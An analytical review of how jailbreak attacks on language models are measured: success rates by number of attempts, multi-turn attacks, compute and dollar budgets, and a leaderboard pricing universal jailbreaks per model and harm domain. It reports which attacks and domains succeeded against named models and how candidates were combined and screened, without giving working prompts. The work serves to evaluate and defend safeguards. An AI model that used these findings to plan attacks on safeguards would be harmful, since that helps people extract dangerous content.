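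Some of Fable 5's resistance came from not answering. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56 percent of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8 and 76 percent for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, the tree search succeeded 9.7 percent of the time against Fable 5, 10.1 percent against Opus 4.8 and 12.1 percent against Fable 5.1. Franco attributes Fable 5's advantage under tree search largely to how often it refuses to engage. When measuring attack effort, though, an empty reply counts the same as a refusal, because the attacker still has to try again. The rate among answered attempts is more useful to a developer who plans to make the model less evasive and wants to know how much resistance it might lose.

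### Single messages and conversations

Attackers can also adapt within a conversation, by building on the model's earlier replies. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared this with single messages on fifteen closed models. Both work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits when customers believe that models need extra protection. Each model received 2,006 single messages and on average about 466 multi-turn attacks, and the order of the models changed a great deal between the two tests:

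| Model | Single message | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
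| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had nearly the same attack success rate on single messages. On multi-turn attacks, Grok had the highest rate of all fifteen models and Nova had the lowest. Turning on Grok's reasoning, with no other change, cut its multi-turn rate by 45 percentage points.

The results for the Nova models also show the limits of the comparison. An attacker with several turns can do anything an attacker with one turn can, so if the two tests used the same requests and equally good attacks, more turns should not make success rarer. The tests evidently differ in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang say they chose the single messages partly because such messages often succeed, and they present the study as comparative rather than causal. The figures therefore show that a ranking from single messages can be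 badly wrong for conversations, but they don't measure how much each extra turn helps an attacker.

Small differences between models in the multi-turn test don't mean much either. Six of the models had rates between 11.2 and 13.5 percent, and with about 466 attacks each, the margin of error is around three percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together.

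Results for single messages and for conversations can change differently between releases. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single messages than Opus 5 did. In conversations, its safety results improved for biological weapons but worsened for surveillance and influence operations.

### Whether a jailbreak works again

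An input that succeeds once may fail the next time. Hughes and colleagues sent each of their successful inputs another 100 times. Text inputs worked again 30 percent of the time on average, images 25 percent and audio 15 percent. The rate for text ranged from 15 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system and doesn't find wordings that work reliably.

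That is true, but 30 percent is still much higher than the rate for a typical attempt. If a request takes several hundred attempts to get through, its per-attempt success probability is probably below 1 percent. When wordings differ in their success probability p, the chance that a wording which has worked once will work again is

(average of p²) / (average of p).

Suppose that 99 out of 100 wordings of a request never work and the other one works 30 percent of the time. An attempt with a random wording succeeds 0.3 percent of the time, but an attacker who has succeeded once can reuse that wording and succeed 30 percent of the time.

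The "any" and "all" metrics can also be far apart. A wording with p = 0.3 succeeds at least once in ten attempts 97 percent of the time, but succeeds in all ten about six times in a million. The "all" metric matters if the attacker wants to build a service on the jailbreak.

Developers face the same issue when they check whether a fix works. A single refusal of a known jailbreak is weak evidence, because a wording with p = 0.3 fails 70 percent of the time without any fix. The chance of seeing only refusals without a fix drops below 5 percent after nine attempts, or after nineteen for a wording with p = 0.15.

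Monteuuis and colleagues, who required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, tested four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Under this stricter rule, the success rate of one refinement attack fell from 96 to 80 percent, but the attacks ranked in the same order. The judge's settings had a larger effect. Another attack scored 86 percent under the ten-verdict rule with the judge's randomness off and 32 percent with it fully on.

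These figures are based on little data. The main text describes ten requests, each run with five random seeds, but the formula for the confidence intervals assumes 1,000 requests. With 50 results, a rate of 80 percent has an interval from about 67 to 89 percent, and repeating the same ten requests widens it further. Monteuuis and colleagues also note that the results may not apply to closed commercial models with more safety training.

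Monteuuis and colleagues sent twenty harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the randomness of the replies set to zero. Haiku's replies were identical 98.5 percent of the time, but Sonnet's only 58.5 percent. So even at this setting, a tester can't assume that one response to a prompt represents the others.

### What developers publish

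Among the large developers, Anthropic publishes the most data on how success rates change with the number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection attacks, which use hidden instructions. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models. The Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 reports success rates on one benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and on tests of coding and computer use at 1 and 200. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and other services, and Google published no prompt injection results.

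This table gives the rates that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and VentureBeat for Opus 4.6:

| Model and setting | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface with extended reasoning, no added safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
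| Opus 4.6, graphical interface with extended reasoning, added safeguards | – | – | – | 57.1% |

Anthropic has since released several newer Opus models, most recently Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its card for that model, Anthropic reports prompt injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test. A customer can't tell from that comparison how many attempts the model can withstand.

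The difficulty of the two settings for Opus 4.6 can't be compared directly, because the tasks and the openings for an attack both differ. The two graphical-interface rows are easier to compare. After 200 attempts, the added safeguards raised the share of cases in which no attack had succeeded from 21 to 43 percent. Results at higher k would show whether the safeguards stopped those attacks or only delayed them.

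### What the slope adds

A team can't work out from a single success rate how much it would gain by limiting attempts. On the Gray Swan benchmark, restricting an attacker to 10 attempts instead of 100 would cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 63 to 34 percent. In the restricted coding environment, the success rate against Opus 4.6 stays at zero through 200 attempts, so a limit within that range would bring no measurable benefit. If the rate were flat but well above zero, some cases would be failing immediately while the rest held, and the team should fix the weak cases before worrying about persistent attackers.

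The slope also shows that the cases differ widely in difficulty. If every case on the Gray Swan benchmark had the same 4.7 percent chance of a bypass per attempt, 99 percent would be bypassed within a hundred attempts. The actual figure was 63 percent, so many cases must be much harder than average. A team with the full record can identify those cases and try to find out why they are harder.

The share of cases in which the defense still held fell from 95.3 percent at one attempt to 66.4 percent at ten and 37 percent at a hundred. The decline sped up, from 30 percent over the first tenfold increase in attempts to 44 percent over the second. If the share fell by 44 percent again, the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts would be about 79 percent. If the success rate instead rose by another 29 points, as it did over each earlier tenfold increase, it would reach 92 percent. The published points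 fit both forecasts about equally well, so a developer who expects attackers to make a thousand attempts needs a longer test or a well-supported model of the curve.

Hughes and colleagues found that the slope b was similar for many models, while a varied widely. When two models have the same b, an attacker needs a fixed multiple of the attempts to break the more resistant one, whatever the target success rate. That multiple is the ratio of the higher a to the lower, raised to the power 1/b. With b = 0.28, raising a by 20 percent roughly doubles the attempts needed. When the slopes differ, the multiple changes with the success rate, and the model that looks safer at ten attempts may be the weaker one at a thousand.

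The slope depends on the attack as well as the model. Hughes and colleagues also combined their random changes with another known technique, which succeeded on only 6.3 percent of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. The combination reached 74 percent after 274 attempts, while the random changes alone needed about 6,000 to reach that rate. A team that measured only the random changes would have overestimated the attempts an attacker needed by a factor of more than twenty.

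## Comparing attacks on equal budgets

Two attacks that each make a hundred attempts can take very different amounts of work, because much of the work may happen before any input reaches the target. A helper model may draft inputs and discard most of them, and a judge may score them. Attackers who have the model's parameters can run a *gradient attack*, which calculates how small changes to an input would affect the model's response. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation used in one step of an attack with that used to generate one 256-token response. A step took 35 times as much computation for an attack that refines its input with a helper model, 92 times as much for a standard gradient attack and 392 times as much for a gradient attack guided by a judge.

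The standard gradient attack submits only one input, at the end of its search. A count of attempts therefore includes only the response to that input, which accounts for less than 0.01 percent of the computation.

### Equal calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack the same limit B on *target calls*. Each response the target generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses an attack collects while warming up. Ten responses requested in one batch count as ten calls. Calls to helper models and judges are counted separately. The attack stops at its first success, and the main result is ASR@B.

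They also report the average number of calls per request, counting B calls for each request on which the attack fails. This average is only a lower bound on the true mean, but it compares attacks more fairly when they all have the same limit.

He and colleagues tested eleven attacks on two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. This table gives average success rates for four of the attacks on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set:

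| Target calls allowed | Rewriting by a helper model | Tree search | Random text changes | Repeated refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

Tree search led random changes by 9 points at five calls, tied with them at 30 and trailed by 7 at 100, so a paper could rank either attack higher depending on the budget it chose. Tree search still needed fewer calls per request on average (39 versus 46) because more of its successes came early.

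Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one attack is better than another. When He and colleagues recalculated some of the curves on 2,000 random resamples of the requests, the general shapes held, but the intervals for some attacks overlapped. Changing the helper model also changed the results. With a different helper of about the same size, repeated refinement reached 63 percent at 100 calls instead of 54.

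Simple attacks did surprisingly well. A published set of eight fixed templates got 91 percent of requests through in at most eight calls. Even when allowed 100 calls each, only one of the other ten attacks, rewriting, did better.

Rewriting looks unbeatable in the table, but the table leaves out the helper's work. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues also calculated the target calls each attack needed to reach a given success rate, and the average number of helper calls it had used by then:

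| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Helper calls for 60% | Target calls for 90% | Helper calls for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| Tree search | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Search with a stored collection of strategies | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| Repeated refinement | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

At 60 percent, each attack that needs fewer target calls needs more helper calls, so the best one depends on which kind of call is scarcer. At 90 percent, the search with stored strategies needs fewer calls of both kinds than tree search, so tree search is a poor choice whichever kind is scarcer. The helper count for the rewriting attack is too low because it excludes calls to a filter model, which checks the attack's drafts before it sends anything to the target.

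Calls also differ in size. He et al. allowed ordinary models up to 1,024 tokens per response and reasoning models up to 3,072. They acknowledge that counting calls leaves out token use, prices and the work of writing templates. Their protocol also does not yet cover conversations.

### Equal computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea of a *work factor* from cryptography, where it means the computational effort needed to break a system. They measure effort in *floating-point operations* (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about

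2 × N × L FLOPs

to process L tokens. Calculating gradients takes roughly twice as much again.

In this example, the target and the judge have 8 billion parameters each, and the helper has 7 billion. The helper's token count of 1,000 is assumed, and the other counts are typical of the tests Ehghaghi and colleagues ran. One TFLOP is a trillion operations.

| Part of one step | Calculation | TFLOPs |
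|---|---|---|
| Target's response | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge's verdict | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| Helper model (refinement attack only) | 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 | 14 |
| Search (gradient attack only) | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 210 |

The 131 stands for 128 candidate inputs tested at each step, plus 3 for the gradient calculation. A step therefore takes 36 TFLOPs for an attack that only fills in templates, 50 for the refinement attack and 246 for the gradient attack.

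The gradient step in this example uses 6.8 times as much compute as the template step. Ehghaghi and colleagues report a similar ratio, 6.4, for the compute needed to get half of the requests past a model without safety training. But they put the template attack's total for that model at 9.2 TFLOPs. That is less than a third of the compute for one judge call at the lengths they state, so their ratios are safer to use than their totals.

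They ran the three attacks for up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests, with ten random seeds. For each limit on the number of steps, they plotted the average computation per request against the share of requests that had got through. This is the *risk-compute curve*. The table gives the success rate after ten steps, followed by the TFLOPs per request at which half of the requests had got through:

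| Model | Template attack | Refinement attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 50%; 52 | 42%; not reached | 31%; not reached |
| The same, after preference training | 67%; 41 | 75%; 80 | 52%; 521 |
| The same, after final reinforcement learning | 90%; 26 | 79%; 72 | 54%; 504 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%; 8 | 99%; 16 | 99%; 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%; 23 | 97%; 39 | 73%; 400 |
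| Qwen3 4B | 86%; 21 | 98%; 31 | 36%; not reached |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 83%; 25 | 75%; 45 | 67%; 189 |

The Tulu 3 models are successive stages of one training process, and the success rates alone show that the earliest of these three stages resisted all three attacks best. Measuring computation also shows how much easier the template attack became. The estimated computation needed to succeed on half of the requests fell by about 50 percent between the first and last rows for Tulu 3.

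Extra safety training increased the computation needed to attack Qwen3 4B with templates or refinement but greatly reduced it for gradient attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks written in natural language, whereas gradient attacks often produce text unlike anything in the training data. Under refinement, the original model was more resistant at small budgets and the retrained one at larger budgets, a difference that a single success rate would not show. Getting the retrained model to comply with cybercrime requests took about a fifth of the computation needed for harassment requests.

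The computation for a successful gradient attack rose twentyfold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7B one, partly because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. The larger model also resisted better, with a success rate after ten steps of 73 percent instead of 99, but the twentyfold increase doesn't mean that it withstood twenty times as many steps. Beyer and colleagues divide FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models, which removes the effect of size. The undivided figure is more useful for estimating what an attacker would pay for the computation.

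The judge distorts the comparison in the other direction. It has 8 billion parameters regardless of the target's size, so at the stated lengths it would account for over 99 percent of the compute in a template step against the 0.5B model. An attacker who reads the replies personally would not need that compute.

The ten-step limit also gave the attacks unequal amounts of computation. Ten template attempts use less computation than two gradient steps, so the study can't show what the template attack would achieve with the gradient attack's full budget. Ten steps is also a very short run for a gradient attack, since Menon and Cheng ran theirs for 250.

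An attack's success rate depends on how it divides its budget as well as on the total. Beyer and colleagues raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, with the same total computation, by using less of it for searching and more for sampling responses. Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. After a full gradient search, one response per request gave a success rate of 20 percent against Gemma 3 1B and 37 percent against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, the rates were 87 percent for Gemma and 79 percent for Llama.

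The best way to use a budget also depends on its unit. Biroli's advice to use a fresh wording for every attempt holds if every response uses the same amount of the budget. When the budget is measured in FLOPs, further replies to the same wording use less of it, because the model can reuse its processing of the input. If processing the input takes as much computation as generating one reply, the optimum under Biroli's fitted model is about four replies per wording. A test designed around a fixed number of calls may therefore miss the strongest attack for a given amount of computation.

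### Discounting slow successes

Menon and Cheng's discounted score is 0 for a failed request and 1 − c × (K/N)² for a successful one. K is the number of extra calls, N is the limit on them, and c is a penalty that they set to 0.2.

Suppose an attack succeeds after ten extra calls and the limit is 20. K/N is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.95. Other choices of c and N give the same success very different scores:

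| | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.9997 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.9992 |
| c = 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9984 |

The published results show the same problem. Menon and Cheng set the limit N to 250 for a gradient attack and 20 for a refinement attack, and tested both on three open models. The discount lowered the gradient attack's success rates by 7.0 to 8.7 points and the refinement attack's by 3.4 to 12 points. Against one model, Zephyr, the refinement attack's rate fell from 60 to 48 percent. With a limit of 250, the discount for the same 20 calls would have lowered that rate by less than a tenth of a point.

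All three of the refinement attack's scores are exactly 0.8 times its success rate, because every success was counted as using all 20 calls. The discount therefore doesn't show which requests succeeded early. The gradient attack also ran to its limit, but Menon and Cheng counted only its steps up to the one that produced its best input.

The choice of c can change which attack ranks higher. Against Mistral 7B, the refinement attack succeeded on 31 percent of requests and a single persuasive rewording on 25 percent. The rewording has no penalty, so its score stays at 25. Refinement scores 24.8 with c = 0.2, just behind the rewording, and 25.1 with c = 0.19, just ahead. A gap this small is meaningless on 100 requests, but the method includes no justification for setting c to 0.2.

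Menon and Cheng justify the penalty by noting that each call gives the provider another chance to detect the attack. That risk depends on how many calls the attacker makes, not on the tester's limit N, so dividing by N measures it poorly. They recommend reporting the plain success rate alongside the discounted one, which at least lets readers undo the discount.

### Jailbreaks copied from the internet

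Boreiko and colleagues also count FLOPs, but they object that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack using zero FLOPs, because an attacker who copies a jailbreak from a website does no computation to find it.

In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the most successful attack, a random search over added text, also used the least computation. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) found instead that attacks based on prompting tended to use computation more efficiently than those based on optimisation. The disagreement may come partly from the random search starting with a template and added text that someone had already prepared. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that this hides some of the effort the attack requires.

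They reply that developers will probably patch public jailbreaks, so these won't work for long. The results from He and colleagues partly support this. The eight published templates got 97 percent of requests past GPT-4o, but only 33 percent past GPT-5 and 11 percent past both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He and colleagues used a different judge for the newer models, but when they tested the two gpt-oss models with both judges, the rates differed by only 3 and 6 points. The newer models may be harder to attack in general, rather than patched against these templates. Even 11 percent is a lot for an attack that anyone can copy.

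Copying also uses some of the budget, because the attacker has to find out which jailbreak works. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) notes that trying n known jailbreaks on each of T requests takes n × T evaluations, which it considers unrealistically expensive for an average attacker. With 50 jailbreaks and 100 requests, that is 5,000 evaluations. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the target's responses and the judge's verdicts, so the cost of their template attack is never zero.

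None of these replies helps in the period between a jailbreak's publication and its fix, when everyone can use what one person did the work to find. Testers should therefore report the resources needed to find a new jailbreak separately from those needed to use a known one, because a high FLOPs figure for the search is not reassuring if a public jailbreak already works.

### Matching the unit to the decision

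A provider deciding how many attempts to allow each account needs success rates by number of calls to the target model, because it can limit calls but not an attacker's computation. It should also look at the strongest attack at each limit it is considering. In He and colleagues' results, lowering the limit from 100 calls to five reduces the success rate of random text changes from 79 to 27 percent, but reduces the rewriting attack's success rate only from 99 to 84 percent.

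A call limit also can't stop an attacker from searching on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient search on the 0.5B Qwen model and tried the resulting inputs on an 8B model. Within ten steps, 15 percent of the HarmBench requests succeeded. The rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so more searching of this kind would probably have added little.

Computation is the better unit for open-weight models, since anyone can download and run them without a call limit. But developers should convert FLOPs into time before deciding whether the computation required would deter anyone. The gradient runs in *Risk Under Pressure* took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Doubling that time would hardly matter to an attacker. For closed models, calls or dollar cost are more practical units, because outsiders usually don't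 know how many parameters the model has and so can't calculate the FLOPs.

For any of these decisions, a curve of attack success against budget is more useful than a single score, because the rankings of attacks and models can change as the budget grows. If testers log every call to the target, the helper and the judge, along with its token count, they can draw the curve in whichever unit a reader needs without rerunning the attack.

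## The price of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard reports how many dollars an attacker would spend on a model's API, the paid service through which programs send it inputs, before finding a universal jailbreak. Counts of calls and FLOPs measure the work in an attack but not its cost. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues published the dollar figure for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The highest price is more than a hundred times the lowest, but it is a statistical bound, not an amount anyone paid.

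### Combining known techniques

The test started from 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 techniques, such as role-play and document completion, can carry a harmful request by themselves. Another 21, such as appeals to authority, support an attack without carrying the request. The rest are 17 techniques that change the form of the text and 6 scripted follow-up messages. Each *candidate* combined one request-carrying technique with others, including at most one change of form. These rules allow more than 100 million candidates, far too many to test.

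A program therefore drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500, favouring techniques that had worked before. Both pools used each request-carrying technique about equally often. The tester did not tailor the choices to any one model.

Running all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model. To save money, Timm and colleagues used a three-stage filter, applied separately to each combination of candidate, model and domain:

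| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model and loses few good candidates. A candidate that works 75 percent of the time will succeed on at least four of eight requests 97 percent of the time, while one that works 10 percent of the time will do so only 0.5 percent of the time.

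In each domain, half of the requests state a harmful aim openly and half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use. As a baseline, Timm and colleagues sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. None of the four models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical questions at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. Almost all the successes in the main test therefore required a jailbreak.

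### Random and expert search

A jailbreak counts in this table if it is universal in at least one of the five domains:

| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of each | Found among 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | $58 | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | $278 | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | 0 |

According to the report, expert selection found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random selection. The expert pool was only half the size of the random one, and per candidate the expert did 12 times as well against Grok and 26 times as well against Gemini. At these rates, a random search needs an average of 16 candidates to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini. An attacker with the expert's list would need between one and three candidates.

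The expert concentrated on a few effective techniques, while the random pool included many that made no difference or lowered the success rate. Expert candidates were also more likely to work in several domains. But both searches found much the same weak spots, and their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. Random search is therefore a cheap way to find where a safeguard is weak, although it greatly understates how often a knowledgeable attacker would succeed there.

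Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology, even against Grok and Gemini. Their filters may explain this. Without a jailbreak, Grok's API rejected more than 80 percent of the biological requests before the model generated anything, and Gemini's rejected nearly all of them. Neither rejected any of the cyber or explosives requests at that stage. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that developers began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that dangerous biology is easier to separate from legitimate work than dangerous chemistry is.

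Early rejection can't explain all of the resistance. GPT-5.6 Sol's API let through at least 80 percent of the plain chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosives requests, yet no candidate became universal in those domains. Grok's API rejected 39 percent of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still one of its weak domains.

### The dollar formula

The average cost is simply what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first that works. This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. A candidate that passes goes through a longer confirmation test, which brings its total to 103 attempts. For one model and one domain, the expected cost is

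cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V/W) × R.

The price per attempt, c, is the average API charge for the tokens in one attempt. The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and the share s that pass screening get another 95 each.

The attacker expects to try V/W candidates, where V is the number of candidates in the pool and W is their total *weight*. A candidate's weight is its chance of passing the screening multiplied by its chance of passing confirmation, so a candidate certain to pass both adds 1 to W.

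R is the correction for near-duplicates. It is 1 when the working candidates have nothing in common and grows as they share more techniques.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 5 percent of candidates pass screening, the pool has 1,000 candidates with a total weight of 10, and R is 2. Each candidate takes an average of 12.75 attempts (8 + 0.05 × 95), which cost $0.255. The attacker goes through 100 candidates (1,000/10) for $25.50. Multiplying by R to account for near-duplicates brings the total to $51.

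Screening saves most of the money. Without it, an attacker who ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would spend $2.06 per candidate and about $412 in total, if the weights stayed the same.

### Why confirmation takes 103 attempts

The confirmation test has to distinguish a candidate that works 75 percent of the time from one that works 85 percent of the time. The sample-size calculation allows a 5 percent chance of accepting the weaker candidate and requires an 80 percent chance of accepting the stronger one. In a normal distribution, these percentages correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a single attempt is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433, for the weaker candidate and √(0.85 × 0.15), or 0.357, for the stronger one. The number of attempts is therefore

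K = [(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. The 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. Halving it raises the sample to 441, because the gap is squared.

The cost formula then uses a more lenient pass mark than this calculation implies. To pass, a candidate needs only 78 successes in 103 attempts, just over 75 percent. A candidate whose true rate is exactly 75 percent would therefore pass almost half the time, rather than 5 percent of the time. Limiting false acceptances to 5 percent would require a pass mark of 85 successes.

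### What near-duplicates do to the price

To measure how alike two candidates are, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, after removing any technique that every candidate uses. Two candidates with three techniques each, two of them in common, have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. If n working candidates have equal weight and an average overlap of ρ, the correction is

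R = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

This has the same form as the design effect for families of similar prompts. Ten working candidates with an average overlap of one ninth give the example's R of 2. An average overlap of 0.5 would give an R of 5.5, and ten identical candidates would give 10.

If 10 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker in the formula tries them in random order, the first success takes about as long whether the ten are near-copies or completely different. The correction is based on the idea that ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks, which isn't true for this attacker. The expected cost in the example is therefore closer to $25 than to $51.

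Similarity does matter in other ways, because a developer who blocks the shared trick may disable all ten jailbreaks at once, and an attacker whose own collection lacks that trick may find none of them. R helps indicate how many separate weaknesses a model has, but reporting it separately would be clearer than including it in the price.

### Two prices for the same model

The formula gives these costs for the two vulnerable models, with and without screening:

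| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

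Even with screening, every modelled cost is higher than the model's average cost of $58 or $278. This is partly because the average leaves out the correction for near-duplicates and counts every universal jailbreak as one, while the formula counts borderline ones as less than one. The formula adjusts each measured success rate before calculating the chance of passing confirmation, treating 50 percent or less as zero and 90 percent or more as certain success. A candidate measured at exactly 75 percent then has only about a 37 percent chance of passing.

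The two methods can rank domains differently. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, the lowest of any domain. But cyber has the highest modelled cost of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just reached 75 percent.

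The average cost per jailbreak can be lower for one domain than for the whole model because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts only once in the overall figure. If a tester spends $100 in each of five domains and finds the same ten jailbreaks in all of them, the cost is $10 per jailbreak in each domain but $50 overall.

In the technical results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology. These results don't support the launch statement's further claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain.

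Chance affects the averages too. For Grok's 63 successes out of 1,000, the 95 percent interval is about 50 to 80 successes, or a cost of roughly $46 to $74. For Gemini's 18 successes, the cost range is about $180 to $440. These ranges assume the candidates are independent, which isn't quite true, but the gap between the two models is probably real.

### What "more than $14,200" means

If no candidate works, W is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with 3, following the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, probably no more than about 0.3 percent of similar candidates are universal, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average to find one.

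In the example at $0.02 per attempt, a pool in which no candidate passes screening would give a lower bound of 0.02 × 8 × 1,000/3, or about $53. That is almost the same as the $51 for the pool that did contain jailbreaks. The bound depends on the price of an attempt and the size of the pool, so a cheap test that finds no jailbreaks can't show that finding one is expensive.

This makes it puzzling that the published bound is $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and domain with no success, even though the models' prices differ. FAR.AI's average cost implies that it spent about $3,650 on random search against Grok, where the first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost no more than about 9 cents. At that price, the formula gives a bound of roughly $240 for Grok in biology, or $3,100 without screening. The $14,200 must rest on some assumption common to all the models,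 perhaps the price of the most expensive one. For Grok, at least, it is safer to take the figure as a sign that no universal jailbreak was found than as an estimate of what one would cost.

The report also overstates what its calculation shows, which is a lower bound on the *average* cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It says one can be 95 percent confident that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists, but a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3 percent of candidates work, about a quarter of attackers will find one within their first 100, and nearly two thirds will spend less than the average.

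A rate of 0.3 percent would also leave 300,000 jailbreaks undiscovered among 100 million possible candidates. The bound does not cover other kinds of attack, either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks.

### How far to trust the dollar figure

The judge's mistakes probably make the weak models look slightly stronger than they are. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks (23.6 percent), and it missed a third of the jailbreaks in biology. It wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the responses that were not jailbreaks.

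The judge missed 23.6 percent of real jailbreaks, but a candidate's measured rate is off by less than that. For the two vulnerable models in the check, human labellers found that 6 of 194 accepted responses were not jailbreaks and that 58 of 206 rejected responses were. At these error rates, a candidate that the judge scores at 75 percent really works on about 80 percent of requests, and one scored at 68 percent works on about 75 percent. The test therefore probably excluded some candidates that should have counted. Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros. People found no jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though both are older than the two models that resisted.

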